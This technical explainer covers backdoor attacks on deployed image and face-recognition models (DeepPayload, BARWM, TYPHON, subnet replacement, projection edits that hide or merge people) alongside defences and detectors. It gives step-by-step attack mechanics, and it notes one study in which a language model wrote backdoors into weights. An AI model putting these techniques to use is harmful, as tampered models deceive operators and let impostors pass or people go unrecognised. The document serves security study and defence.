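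Wickens and colleagues state that the method works for any format that stores a computation graph, including Apple's CoreML and Intel's OpenVINO, but all their examples are in ONNX. The claim is plausible because these formats describe networks with similar operations, though each has its own limits on what a graph may contain. The researchers also write that such backdoors survive fine-tuning, the further training that many companies give a downloaded model. There is good reason to expect this, since the added operations contain few or no weights for the training to change, but they report no test of it.

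### Changing only the weights

Anyone who looks at a model's graph can see an added branch. Wei and colleagues developed BARWM, a method for adding a backdoor without one. They collected 38,387 Android apps and extracted 89 models from them. Phone formats don't support training, but the files contain the whole architecture and all the weights, so they could build a trainable network with the same layers. They copied the weights into it and checked that it gave the same answers as the original. They then retrained it with a backdoor and converted the result back into the phone format.

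The trigger is also different. A separate network hides a short text in each picture by changing the colours very slightly, and the changes vary from picture to picture. A person would struggle to tell the altered picture from the original. The retrained model learns to give the attacker's answer whenever the hidden text is there.

Wei and colleagues needed pictures for the retraining, and found suitable ones by reading the label lists stored in the apps. They could attack only 11 of the 40 image classifiers among the 89 models, because they did not understand the others well enough. On those 11, the average attack success rate was 96.4 percent, against 83.9 percent for their version of DeepPayload. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 91.2 to 91.1 percent, and on several models it rose, perhaps because they also learned something useful from the retraining. On four standard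 ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell more, by between 3 and 9 points.

The invisible trigger depends on each picture's exact colours, so the attacker has to add it to the image itself and can't just put a sticker on a road sign. The text-hiding technique that Wei and colleagues borrowed can survive printing and photographing, but they measured their success rates on digital test images. BARWM is best suited to apps that accept uploaded pictures. DeepPayload's cruder trigger is more practical for an app that uses only the live camera on someone else's phone.

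TYPHON, an attack from 2026, requires no training. According to Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds a phone model in an editable form, calculates new values for selected weights and writes them in. It can make the model less accurate in general or add a backdoor that leaves its answers on ordinary pictures correct. Yujin Huang led both the TYPHON work and the survey that describes the attack as practical, so that assessment isn't independent.

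A toy example shows how a calculation can replace training. Suppose the last step of a network computes a score from two numbers, h₁ and h₂:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

If h₂ is close to 0 for ordinary pictures and 2 for pictures with the trigger, raising w₂ by 5 adds 10 to the score of every triggered picture and almost nothing to the others. Finding a number in the network that behaves like h₂ is harder than calculating the change, and Huang and colleagues identify this search for the right weights as the main obstacle to such attacks.

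*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for protecting models, gives some idea of how often this kind of editing works on real apps. It writes watermarks into phone models so that their owners can recognise stolen copies. Such a watermark is a backdoor, because the model gives an agreed answer to pictures with a secret mark. THEMIS rebuilds the model file from the public description of its format and calculates the new weights without training. It succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. The "read-only" label on phone models therefore describes a limit of the official software, and the files themselves can still be edited. But editing without training can lower accuracy, by as much as 12.8 points when no labelled pictures were available, which is about as much as Johann's purple dot did. Subnet replacement can even write a backdoor into weights that the attacker hasn't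 read.

### How visible each change is

Free programs such as Netron draw a model's computation graph as a diagram. In HiddenLayer's diagrams, the backdoor is an obvious extra set of branches next to the original network.

| Attack | Change to the model file | What a diagram of the graph shows | What the trigger looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPayload | A small second network and a switch | A second path from picture to answer | An ordinary object, such as an icon on a phone |
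| ShadowLogic | Added operations | Extra branches | A red square, a person with a cup, or no added mark |
| BARWM | Retrained weights | Nothing unusual | Colour changes too slight to notice |
| TYPHON | Selected weights | Nothing unusual | Depends on the attack, and some need none |

File size is a poor indicator of this tampering. At four bytes per weight, DeepPayload's detector adds about 0.12 megabytes to a 14-megabyte MobileNetV2 model, an increase of less than one percent.

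Li and colleagues suggest scanning models for suspicious structures, which could detect DeepPayload and ShadowLogic. An app store is in a good position to do this because it receives every app before users do. But legitimate networks also have parallel branches, so a scanner would need a reference for what a normal graph looks like for each type of model. It would not detect the tampering in the retrained or recalculated models.

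Comparing hashes exposes all four, but only to someone who has the developer's original hash. Ordinary users don't have it, and the developer rarely sees the altered copies, which circulate outside the official store.

Even this comparison would miss one backdoor in the survey by Huang and colleagues. Developers usually shrink a model for phones by rounding its weights to whole numbers from a small range. Another research team prepared models whose backdoor is inactive at full precision and becomes active after this rounding. A developer who downloads and tests such a model, then shrinks and signs it, will sign a model with an active backdoor.

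### Tying the model to its app

Three of the DeepPayload researchers, Hua, Li and Wang, also built a defence. *MMGuard* describes their tool, which adds two protections to a finished Android app without retraining the model or changing the app's own code. The tool replaces the app's copy of TensorFlow with a modified one.

The first protection is a hash check. When the app prepares its model, the modified TensorFlow computes the file's hash and compares it with a stored value. If they differ, it stops and the user gets no result. MMGuard uses MD5, an old hash function for which people can produce two different files with the same hash. This requires control over both files, so it wouldn't help someone alter an existing model, but it could help a supplier who prepares a harmless model and a malicious one together. Using SHA-256 instead would prevent this.

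The second protection makes a stolen model useless in another app. MMGuard generates a series of numbers from a secret that the developer chooses, and subtracts them from the weights in some layers. If a weight is 0.30 and the matching number is 0.75, the file contains −0.45. The genuine app adds 0.75 back while the model is running to recover 0.30. An app with the wrong secret might add 0.10 and get −0.35, and thousands of wrong weights make the model's answers worthless. In the demonstration, a stolen model classified a picture of a table and chairs as a purse.

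Preparing the model took 449 milliseconds longer on average across five networks, ranging from 112 milliseconds for the small MobileNet to 952 for ResNet50. This delay occurs only once, when the user first uses the feature, and each picture after that takes at most 16 milliseconds longer. Hua and colleagues report that the tool worked automatically on 37 of 58 apps, while Huang and colleagues report 37 of 43 in their later survey. Both groups attribute the failures mainly to models or operations that the tool didn't support.

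This check is weak because it runs inside the app. An attacker who repackages the app to change its model can also change the modified TensorFlow, for example so that it no longer compares the hashes. The secret isn't safe either, because the app uses it every time the model runs, and an attacker can watch this on their own phone. Hua and colleagues recommend keeping the secret and the expected hash on a server or in a trusted execution environment. That makes them harder to steal or replace, but the code that acts on the comparison is still in the package. Huang and colleagues list this dependence on code the attacker can change as an open problem for the whole approach. The 34 apps that resisted DeepPayload by checking their own signer have the same weakness, and their protection held against an automatic program that didn't try to remove it.

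The check is much stronger against someone who can replace the model but not the app. If an attacker intercepts a download or overwrites a model in shared storage, the victim still runs the developer's code, which Android verified at installation. A hash or signature check in that code will reject the altered model, and the attacker cannot easily disable the check.

A check for repackaging has to run outside the altered app. A bank, for example, can check the app when a customer's phone connects to its server. Google's Play Integrity service can report to the server whether the app is the version that Google Play distributes. People with full control of their own phones have sometimes found ways around such services. Play Integrity also doesn't cover models that the app downloads later, so the developer has to sign those separately.

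## Subnet replacement: a backdoor written into weights the attacker has never read

BARWM doesn't change the computation graph, but the attacker has to copy the victim's weights and retrain them. Subnet replacement needs neither step. The attacker prepares a very narrow network in advance and writes it over a thin slice of the victim's model. This is a gray-box attack because the attacker only needs to know the architecture. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Subnet Replacement*, argued that it works on any model of a given architecture, whatever its weights. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, added triggers that work in front of a camera and demonstrated the attack on real machines.

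An attacker who can overwrite a model file can usually read it too, but an attack that doesn't use the weights requires no new calculations for each victim. Retraining a victim's model takes pictures and computing power, and the attacker could have to copy 500 megabytes off the machine unnoticed first. A prepared subnet is tiny and fits every model with the architecture it was built for. Many companies start from the same few published architectures, and Qi and colleagues warn of a computer virus that could spread between devices and plant backdoors in the models it finds.

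Attacks that do need the weights are also getting easier. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a general-purpose language model received a network's weights and a plain-language description of a backdoor, and edited the weights to add it. This worked on several architectures and left accuracy on ordinary inputs largely intact.

### Training the narrow network

Each layer of an image network produces a stack of maps, called channels, that show where a feature appears in the picture. One channel may respond to vertical edges and another to patches of fur. VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first layers and 512 in its last. To attack it, Qi and colleagues built a network with the same sequence of layers but a single channel in each. This network is far too small to tell dogs from ships, but it only has to detect the trigger.

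Training adjusts the subnet's weights to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many ordinary pictures x:

[S(x) − 0]² + λ[S(T(x)) − a]²

S(x) is the subnet's output for a picture, and T(x) is the same picture with the trigger added. The first term penalizes any response to an ordinary picture, and the second penalizes any output other than a when the trigger is present. Qi and colleagues set a to 20. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

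Suppose λ is 1 and an untrained subnet outputs 3 for an ordinary picture and 5 for the triggered version. The quantity is then 3² + (5 − 20)² = 234. After training, the outputs might be 0.1 and 19.5, which brings it down to 0.26.

The formula doesn't use the victim's weights, so the attacker can do all the training on their own computer, with ordinary pictures of roughly the right kind, before choosing a victim.

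### Writing it into the victim's model

The attacker now picks one channel in each layer of the victim's model and overwrites it with the matching channel of the subnet. The new channel would still mix with its neighbours, however, so the attacker also cuts the links between them. In a toy layer with three channels, each new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones:

new₁ = w₁₁c₁ + w₁₂c₂ + w₁₃c₃

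new₂ = w₂₁c₁ + w₂₂c₂ + w₂₃c₃

new₃ = w₃₁c₁ + w₃₂c₂ + w₃₃c₃

If the attacker takes over channel 1 and the subnet's weight for this layer is s, the layer becomes:

new₁ = s × c₁

new₂ = w₂₂c₂ + w₂₃c₃

new₃ = w₃₂c₂ + w₃₃c₃

The attacker wrote s in one place and zero in four others without needing any of the old values. Channel 1 now computes exactly what it computed during training, because it receives nothing from channels 2 and 3. Those two channels work as before, except that they no longer receive anything from channel 1.

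In VGG-16, a one-channel path through the thirteen convolutional layers (the ones that scan the picture) has only 135 weights. Cutting its links to other channels means setting about 70,600 more weights to zero. Together, these are about half a percent of the weights in those layers. The model's graph and file size stay the same, so a diagram of the model would not show the change.

At the end of the network, the attacker links the subnet to the score of one category, the target class, and to no other. Suppose a traffic sign model gives a stop sign these scores:

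| | Stop | Speed limit | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the trigger | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Share after softmax | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Score with the trigger | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| Share after softmax | 0.0002% | 99.9998% | almost 0% |

The model still gives "stop" a score of 9, but softmax depends on the differences between scores, and a lead of 13 points makes "speed limit" about 440,000 times as likely as "stop". The trigger would work on any picture where the target class trails the leading class by clearly less than 20 points. An attacker who hasn't read the weights can't know how far apart the model's scores usually are, so it is safer to choose a large value of a.

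### What it costs in accuracy

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and on ImageNet, with its thousand categories. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten models of each architecture and attacked every one. For ImageNet, they attacked the same trained model ten times, each time putting the subnet in randomly chosen channels. These are the medians of the ten runs:

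| Network and pictures | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.24 points |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 points |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 points |

The paper's introduction reports an accuracy drop of only 0.02 percentage points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but the median drop of 0.24 points, or 24 extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures, is a better guide to what an attacker can expect.

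The trigger works almost every time on all of these networks because the subnet operates independently of the rest of the model. The drop in accuracy varies much more. One cause of the drop is that the model loses whatever the overwritten channels used to do. In a layer with 512 channels, one channel is only 0.2 percent of the layer, and others probably respond to similar features. MobileNet-V2 has layers with as few as 16 channels, where one channel is 6 percent. It also has shortcuts that carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in later, so a channel lost early on is missing in several places.

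The subnet also sometimes responds when there is no trigger. A false response of 5 to the stop sign above would raise "speed limit" from 2 to 7, and the model would still answer "stop". But if "stop" scored 4 and "speed limit" 3.5, a false response of 1 would change the answer. ImageNet has many categories that are hard to tell apart, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, which may be why VGG-16 loses more accuracy there than on CIFAR-10.

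A later test by some of the same researchers fits this pattern. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet-101, a large network with wide layers, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.1 to 74.7 percent.

A median gives little information about the worst run, and an attacker who can't measure accuracy on the victim's machine gets only one try at each model. An unlucky choice of channels could cause much more obvious damage than the table shows.

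The results also count against the virus scenario. Qi and colleagues worry most about the devices of ordinary users, who are unlikely to check their models. Many of those devices are phones, whose models tend to be narrow, and a photo app that suddenly gets one more picture in seven wrong will draw complaints. DeepPayload, which adds to the model's structure instead of replacing part of it, lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points in its makers' tests. Subnet replacement is better suited to the wide networks on servers and PCs. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, for example, twenty fixed test pictures would have only about a 5 percent chance of including one that the model newly gets wrong.

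### Triggers in front of a camera

Like DeepPayload's detector, a subnet meant for real objects has to recognise its trigger at many sizes and angles. The training formula allows for this because T can change the trigger from one picture to the next.

Qi and colleagues tried a real trigger in 28 photographs from seven scenes, and the backdoor worked in 21 of them (75 percent). With so few photographs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 87 percent. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because photographs of the same scene resemble each other.

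This version also did more damage to the model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which fell from 73.36 to 67.17 percent. A subnet that tolerates a tilted or dimly lit trigger probably also responds to more things that merely look like the trigger. The extra mistakes affect every user for as long as the tampered model stays in place.

### When the file on disk stays the same

Qi and colleagues also demonstrated how an attacker could deliver the altered weights, both locally, with a program on the machine, and remotely, by breaking in first. One method leaves the model file untouched and substitutes the altered weights when the program that loads the model requests the file from the operating system.

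Many organisations check files with a separate program, such as a nightly scanner that compares hashes with a stored list. The scanner would read the genuine file and get the correct hash while the recognition system ran a backdoored model. A digital signature would not help either, because the scanner would be verifying the genuine file. An audit log like Johann's would show no write to the model, and restoring the file from a backup would only replace one genuine copy with another.

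The verifier has to check the data the recognition program actually received. Hashing the same in-memory copy that the program loads works here, because altered weights produce the wrong hash. The same precaution protects against a file being swapped between the check and the loading.

An attacker who can come between a program and its files may also be able to disable that check, but this takes more work on each target and makes the attack less suitable for a virus. The check also misses changes made to the model in memory after loading. Johann's regular tests on fixed pictures can still help if they compare exact scores, because removing a channel from every layer shifts the scores of most pictures at least slightly, even when the answers stay the same.

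### Looking for the backdoor

An operator without a trustworthy hash can only look for signs of a backdoor in the model or in its behaviour. Qi and colleagues tried three well-known methods on their altered models.

For each category, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put any picture into that category. If one category needs a far smaller patch than the rest, someone has probably planted a trigger for it. Fine-Pruning runs ordinary pictures through the model and removes the channels that respond least, on the assumption that a backdoor is idle until its trigger appears. STRIP examines incoming pictures instead of the model. It blends each one with several others and checks whether the model's answers change. They normally do, but they tend to stay the same if a strong trigger is forcing them.

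Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning failed, and STRIP worked in part. A year later, Xie and colleagues tested the same methods against subnet replacement on ResNet-110 and CIFAR-10, and got different results for two of them:

| Defence | Result in 2022 | Attack success rate in 2023 | Accuracy on ordinary pictures in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | Failed | 1.2% | 91.9% |
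| Fine-Pruning | Failed | 100% | 79.3% |
| STRIP | Partly worked | 88.1% | 81.3% |
| BaDExpert | Not tested | 0.4% | 89.4% |

Neural Cleanse went from failure to near-complete success, perhaps because of how it searches. It improves its patch in small steps, following any rise in the target's score. If the subnet stays at zero until the patch already resembles the trigger, there is no rise to follow, so success may depend on the network and the search settings. STRIP did badly in 2023 even when allowed to reject a tenth of ordinary pictures. Its blending makes the trigger fainter, and a subnet trained on a full-strength trigger may not respond to a faint one.

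Fine-Pruning's failure is more surprising, because a channel that stays near zero on ordinary pictures ought to be among the first pruned. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested Fine-Pruning against DFBA, a similar backdoor that takes over one channel in every layer but the last. Fine-Pruning cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 0.03 percent. They used ResNet18, which has 512 channels in its final layers, whereas ResNet-110 has only 64. Xie and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer and stopped once accuracy had fallen by about ten points. They may have stopped before reaching the subnet's channel, but neither group tested this explanation.

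Xie and colleagues propose BaDExpert, which uses a model's backdoor to detect pictures that contain the trigger. The defender briefly trains one copy of the suspect model on ordinary pictures with deliberately wrong labels, so that it loses its ability to recognise ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger. The defender trains a second copy on correctly labelled pictures, which weakens the backdoor. For each new picture, a filter takes the suspect model's answer and divides the second copy's confidence in that answer by the first copy's. For an ordinary picture of a cat, this might be 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. For a triggered picture that the suspect model classifies as a dog, it might be 0.03 / 0.95, or about 0.03, and the filter rejects the picture.

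The researchers set the threshold so that the filter wrongly rejected one percent of ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, the filter stopped every triggered picture sent to the altered ResNet-101. It needs 2,000 clean pictures for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for ImageNet, and every incoming picture has to go through three networks instead of one. A trigger designed to evade the filter made it noticeably less reliable, though still much better than guessing.

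### Checks that come too early

Much of the research on backdoors assumes that they enter through the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, describes poisoned data as the most intensively studied way to plant one. Defences against poisoning search the training pictures for suspicious examples, or watch for patterns that the model learns unusually fast. They find no trace of subnet replacement, because the attacker changes the model after training, on somebody else's machine. The developer's pictures are clean, the training is normal, and the finished model passes every test before the attack.

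Neural Cleanse and BaDExpert don't need the training data, so they can run on a deployed model. But an operator typically inspects a model only once, on receiving it, and that inspection can't detect a backdoor added later. Likewise, if the operator makes BaDExpert's copies from the clean model, the first copy contains no backdoor that could later respond to the trigger. The operator would have to make new copies regularly from the model in use, and keep them where an attacker who can write to the model can't overwrite them too.

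Xu and Koffas tested four pruning methods on DFBA, and all of them brought its success rate below 10 percent. Three barely affected accuracy, and one needs no pictures because it uses only the weights. Retraining was less dependable. One method reduced the success rate to 5 percent, but two others left it at 100 percent. Their study mentions subnet replacement but doesn't test it. Pruning would probably work on it for similar reasons, the Fine-Pruning result aside. However, pruning changes the weights, so the repaired model no longer matches the developer's hash or signature. An operator who has the original hash is better off restoring the original file.

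### Defences for models already in use

Newer work tries to make stored weights hard to tamper with. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) presents PARDEF, which has three parts. First, it shuffles and rescales each layer's channels using a secret key, without changing the model's answers. Second, it stores the weights in an error-correcting code, which repairs small changes during loading and stops the program if it finds changes too large to repair. Third, it runs the model several times on each picture with slight random changes to the weights, takes a vote, and adds more runs if the result is close.

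PARDEF lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points on the two main types of network tested, and typically slowed each answer by up to 7 percent. Of the three attacks tested, P3A is the most similar to subnet replacement, because it alters whole channels. An attacker who knew how all the parts of the defence worked could still use P3A to spoil 49 to 70 percent of the answers that the model had got right, compared with 80 to 93 percent without PARDEF.

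Duan and colleagues did not test subnet replacement, and there are good reasons to doubt that PARDEF would stop it. Shuffling hides which channels are most sensitive, but this attack works on any channel and needs only the model's architecture, which shuffling doesn't change. The vote takes place only when the two leading answers are close, and raising a score by 20 makes the gap too wide to trigger it. The error-correcting code is the most promising part, because a crude overwrite changes far more weights than the code can repair, so the model wouldn't load. But as with a hash, anyone who knows the method can compute the code. Duan and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the loading program works, which would be enough to encode the altered weights correctly but not to forge a digital signature.

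*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a tool that corrects a backdoored model's answers while the model runs, without changing its weights. The tool relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious pictures, and the paper covers backdoors planted during training, so the tool's value against a replaced subnet is unknown.

There may be no general way to recognise tampered weights just by inspecting them. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites a proof that some backdoors are computationally indistinguishable from clean weights, meaning that no practical program can tell the two apart. Subnet replacement is much cruder. It leaves a channel in every layer that exchanges nothing with neighbouring channels, and tens of thousands of exact zeros around it, which a scanner could look for. Some legitimate models also contain many zeros because their developers removed weights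 to save space, so the scanner would need to look for the isolated path.

The proof applies to someone who sees only one model. A defender who also has the original's hash can detect any change, however well hidden. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, demonstrates this. The producer signs a list with the hash of every file in the model, and a verifier recomputes the hashes before loading. The verifier accepted the original and rejected the altered version, identifying the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. Checking only the files that seem important is risky, since an attacker can alter the others.

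That verifier doesn't detect changes made after its check. *Michscan* (2025) examines the running model from outside by measuring the device's power use. Different weights cause slightly different power use, so the method compares the measurements with a recording of the genuine model. In tests on a small microcontroller with four models, it detected all three kinds of tampering from the power used for five inputs. An attacker who controls the software can't easily fake such a measurement, but somebody has to attach measuring equipment to the device. The method was designed for very small models on simple chips, and a server running many programs at once would be much harder to measure.

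## Weight edits that make face recognition fail for chosen people

Subnet replacement raises the score of one category, such as "speed limit", when a trigger is in view. Most face recognition networks have no such categories. Their developers can't know in advance whom a customer will enrol, so they train the network to help judge whether two photographs show the same person. An attacker can edit the weights so that this judgement fails for particular people. The person's own face then acts as the trigger, so nobody has to wear a sticker.

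### Comparing faces as vectors

The network turns each photograph into a vector, a row of numbers that works like an arrow pointing in some direction. FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, reduces a picture of 76,800 colour values to 512 numbers. Training makes the arrows for one person point in nearly the same direction and spreads different people far apart. To compare two photographs, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors a and b:

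cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions of a and b and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for opposite arrows. The system declares a match if the similarity is above a threshold.

Suppose a toy network produces only two numbers per photograph:

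Alice: (1, 7) and (−1, 7)

Ben: (7, 1) and (7, −1)

Each arrow has length √50. Alice's two photographs have a similarity of (−1 + 49) / 50 = 0.96, and so do Ben's. The highest similarity between a photograph of Alice and one of Ben is (7 + 7) / 50 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.6, the system gets every pair right.

A face template is a stored vector of this kind, often the average of the vectors from several photographs. Replacing the template is a separate attack. The two attacks below change only the network.

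### Guessing weights that let an impostor in

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, describe an intruder who wants a face recognition system to accept their face as a chosen user's. The intruder has administrator access to the machine but can't alter the camera's picture.

It is hard to tell which weights would have this effect, so the attack finds them by trial and error. A program picks a random 1 percent of the weights in one layer, adds random numbers to them and tests the altered network on about 10,000 pictures. After a batch of trials, it keeps the version that most often accepts the impostor as the target, provided accuracy on all other pictures has fallen by less than 1.5 percentage points. It then starts again from that version with a different set of weights.

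Dumford and Scheirer attacked a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. They enrolled 500 people by averaging the vectors of 100 photographs of each person. The unmodified system judged 88.7 percent of its test cases correctly. They changed only the first layer, because that had worked best in a trial with handwritten digits. Each guess changed about 94 of the layer's 9,408 weights.

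They tried 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 guesses for each. For 38 percent of the pairs, the program found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15 percent of the time. For 15 percent of the pairs, the rate was at least 40 percent, and a few networks reached 75 percent. At 40 percent, an impostor with three tries would get in about 78 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent. The limit of 1.5 points applies to the average over everyone else, so false acceptances could rise by more than that for a few other strangers.

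The search took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors to try a couple of hundred guesses, and the attacker needs thousands of labelled face photographs to test them. Dumford and Scheirer found that 62 percent of their pairs didn't reach even the lower mark, though they are confident that the right settings would work for any pair.

### Flattening one direction

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) replaced the guessing with a calculation. The attack changes only the last layer and requires some photographs of the people it targets, but no training. It uses projection, which flattens space along one direction, as the midday sun flattens a statue into a shadow on the ground.

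To hide Alice, the attacker averages the directions of her photographs, which gives (0, 1), or straight up, and flattens that direction. In the toy network, this sets every second number to zero:

Alice: (1, 0) and (−1, 0)

Ben: (7, 0) and (7, 0)

Alice's photographs now have a similarity of −1, so the system treats them as showing different people, while Ben's still match. Alice's arrows shared a long upward part and differed slightly sideways. The projection removed the shared part and left only the difference. The same happens with points clustered around the North Pole. Seen from the centre of the Earth, they lie in nearly the same direction, but when flattened onto the plane of the equator, they surround the centre on all sides.

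The toy network now wrongly matches Alice's first photograph with Ben's, because only a line is left and a line has just two directions. FaceNet has 511 dimensions left, in which two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so Alice's photographs rarely match anyone's, including her own. The change barely affects matching for other people, because losing one dimension out of 512 increases 1 − cos(a, b) by about 0.2 percent for a typical pair of photographs.

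To make the system treat Alice and Ben as the same person, the attacker flattens the direction that separates them, (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). This replaces both numbers in each vector with their average:

Alice: (4, 4) and (3, 3)

Ben: (4, 4) and (3, 3)

All four arrows point the same way, so Alice and Ben can travel on each other's passports. In 512 dimensions the match is less exact. The projection also shortens both people's arrows, which roughly doubles 1 − cos(a, b) between two photographs of either person, so a similarity of 0.8 drops to 0.6. The attacker compensates by stretching space by a factor of about 1.4 in the direction the two people now share. More stretching merges them more reliably but distorts everyone else's arrows more.

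The last layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. Flattening a direction d, written as an arrow of length 1, means multiplying by another table:

P = I − ddᵀ

Multiplying a vector by I leaves it unchanged, and multiplying it by ddᵀ gives the part that lies along d. The attacker computes PW in advance and stores it in place of W. PW is the same size as W, so the computation graph doesn't change.

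### The chosen people and everyone else

Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on a collection called CASIA-WebFace. They measured ordinary accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the different people look alike. For each attack they chose people at random from a separate collection, used 90 percent of those people's photographs for the calculation and measured success on the rest. These are averages over 100 attacks:

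| Network and test | Original accuracy | Accuracy with one person hidden | Hidden person's pairs rejected | Accuracy with two people merged | Merged pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

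In the first row, hiding a person caused about two extra mistakes in 6,000 pairs. Telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which makes people easier to hide but harder to merge. An operator can therefore weaken the merging attack by using lookalikes to set the threshold, but the system will then reject more genuine users.

People who look very different were no harder to merge. The edited network matched the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson in 98.47 percent of pairs, according to the 2024 revision of the paper. The figure was 91.51 percent in the abstract of the first version, which Schneier (2023) reprinted in *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems*.

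Zehavi and colleagues compare their success rate for merging with an average of about 37 percent for Dumford and Scheirer's attack. That average probably covers only the pairs for which the random search found something, which would make the real gap wider, although the two teams used different networks and tests.

The edit is less likely to hide someone from a camera network than the table suggests. If each comparison has a 2.6 percent chance of a match, a fugitive who passes ten cameras has about a 23 percent chance of being matched at least once, assuming the comparisons are independent.

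An attacker can also make several edits to one model, and different attackers can edit it without knowing about each other. With ten celebrities hidden in the same network, each edit still worked more than 96 percent of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell from 99.35 to 98.87 percent. Accuracy falls further as the number of edits grows. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) repeated the attack on FaceNet in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper. Accuracy fell from 99.8 to 89.8 percent after they merged 40 pairs of people, and by about 3 points after they hid 40 people.

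Some networks resist repeated edits better than others. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors of several leading networks nearly fit into a space with fewer dimensions, so they have fewer useful directions to lose. According to Bowditch's website, the accuracy of one of these networks, ArcFace, drops sharply as an attacker hides more people, then unexpectedly recovers. The researchers call this a weak defence and show how an attacker can overcome it.

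All these tests computed both vectors of a pair with the edited network. This fits the scenario in Zehavi and colleagues' paper, where the attacker edits the model before anyone deploys it. If an intruder edited a system already in use, the stored templates would have been made with the old weights. In the toy example, Ben's old template is (7, 0), and Alice's new vector (4, 4) has a similarity of only 0.71 to it. Merging would therefore be less reliable until people enrolled again. Hiding would still work, because Alice's new vectors are at a right angle to her old template, (0, 7).

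### What ordinary tests miss

An accuracy test such as LFW measures how well the network recognizes the people in the test, so the score barely changes if the hidden person isn't one of them.

Trigger searches fail because a network edited by projection has no patch or accessory to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a patch. The method in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) looks for accessories, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The correct accessory was among its top five suggestions 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for trying everything.

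Some backdoors need both a particular person and a trigger. In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) trained versions of FaceNet that accept one chosen impostor as one chosen victim, but only with a pattern added to the picture. This worked 98.7 percent of the time with a large checkerboard and 39 percent on average with a small square. Border officers can defeat a backdoor that depends on glasses by asking travellers to take them off, but this doesn't stop a backdoor that depends only on the person's face.

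Comparing two photographs of an affected person would quickly expose the edit. They fail to match about 97 percent of the time, while the original FaceNet gets fewer than 1 percent of LFW pairs wrong. An employer could compare two recent photographs of every enrolled employee and investigate anyone who doesn't match, and police could do the same with a watch list. An affected employee would also complain the first time they were refused entry, but a fugitive would not report a failed match.

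Merging is harder to find this way, because the operator needs photographs of both people. Checking every pair among 10,000 employees takes about 50 million comparisons, which a computer can manage once it has the vectors. But if the impostor is an outsider, the operator has no photograph of them to test.

### Signs inside the network

After a projection, the last layer's 512 outputs can vary in only 511 independent directions, while ordinary training almost always leaves all 512. A program can check for the missing direction without any photographs. However, Zehavi and colleagues also developed a version of their attack that evades this check, so passing it doesn't prove that a network is intact.

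Khan and colleagues' detector relies on the attack changing only the last layer. It measures the similarity of two photographs twice, once from the final vectors and once from the output of an earlier layer. It then converts each measurement into a probability that the photographs show different people, based on 64 known pairs of the same person and 64 of different people. Suppose the earlier layer gives 0.98 for photographs of Alice and Ben, and the last layer gives 0.03. The difference of 0.95 suggests that someone has merged Alice and Ben.

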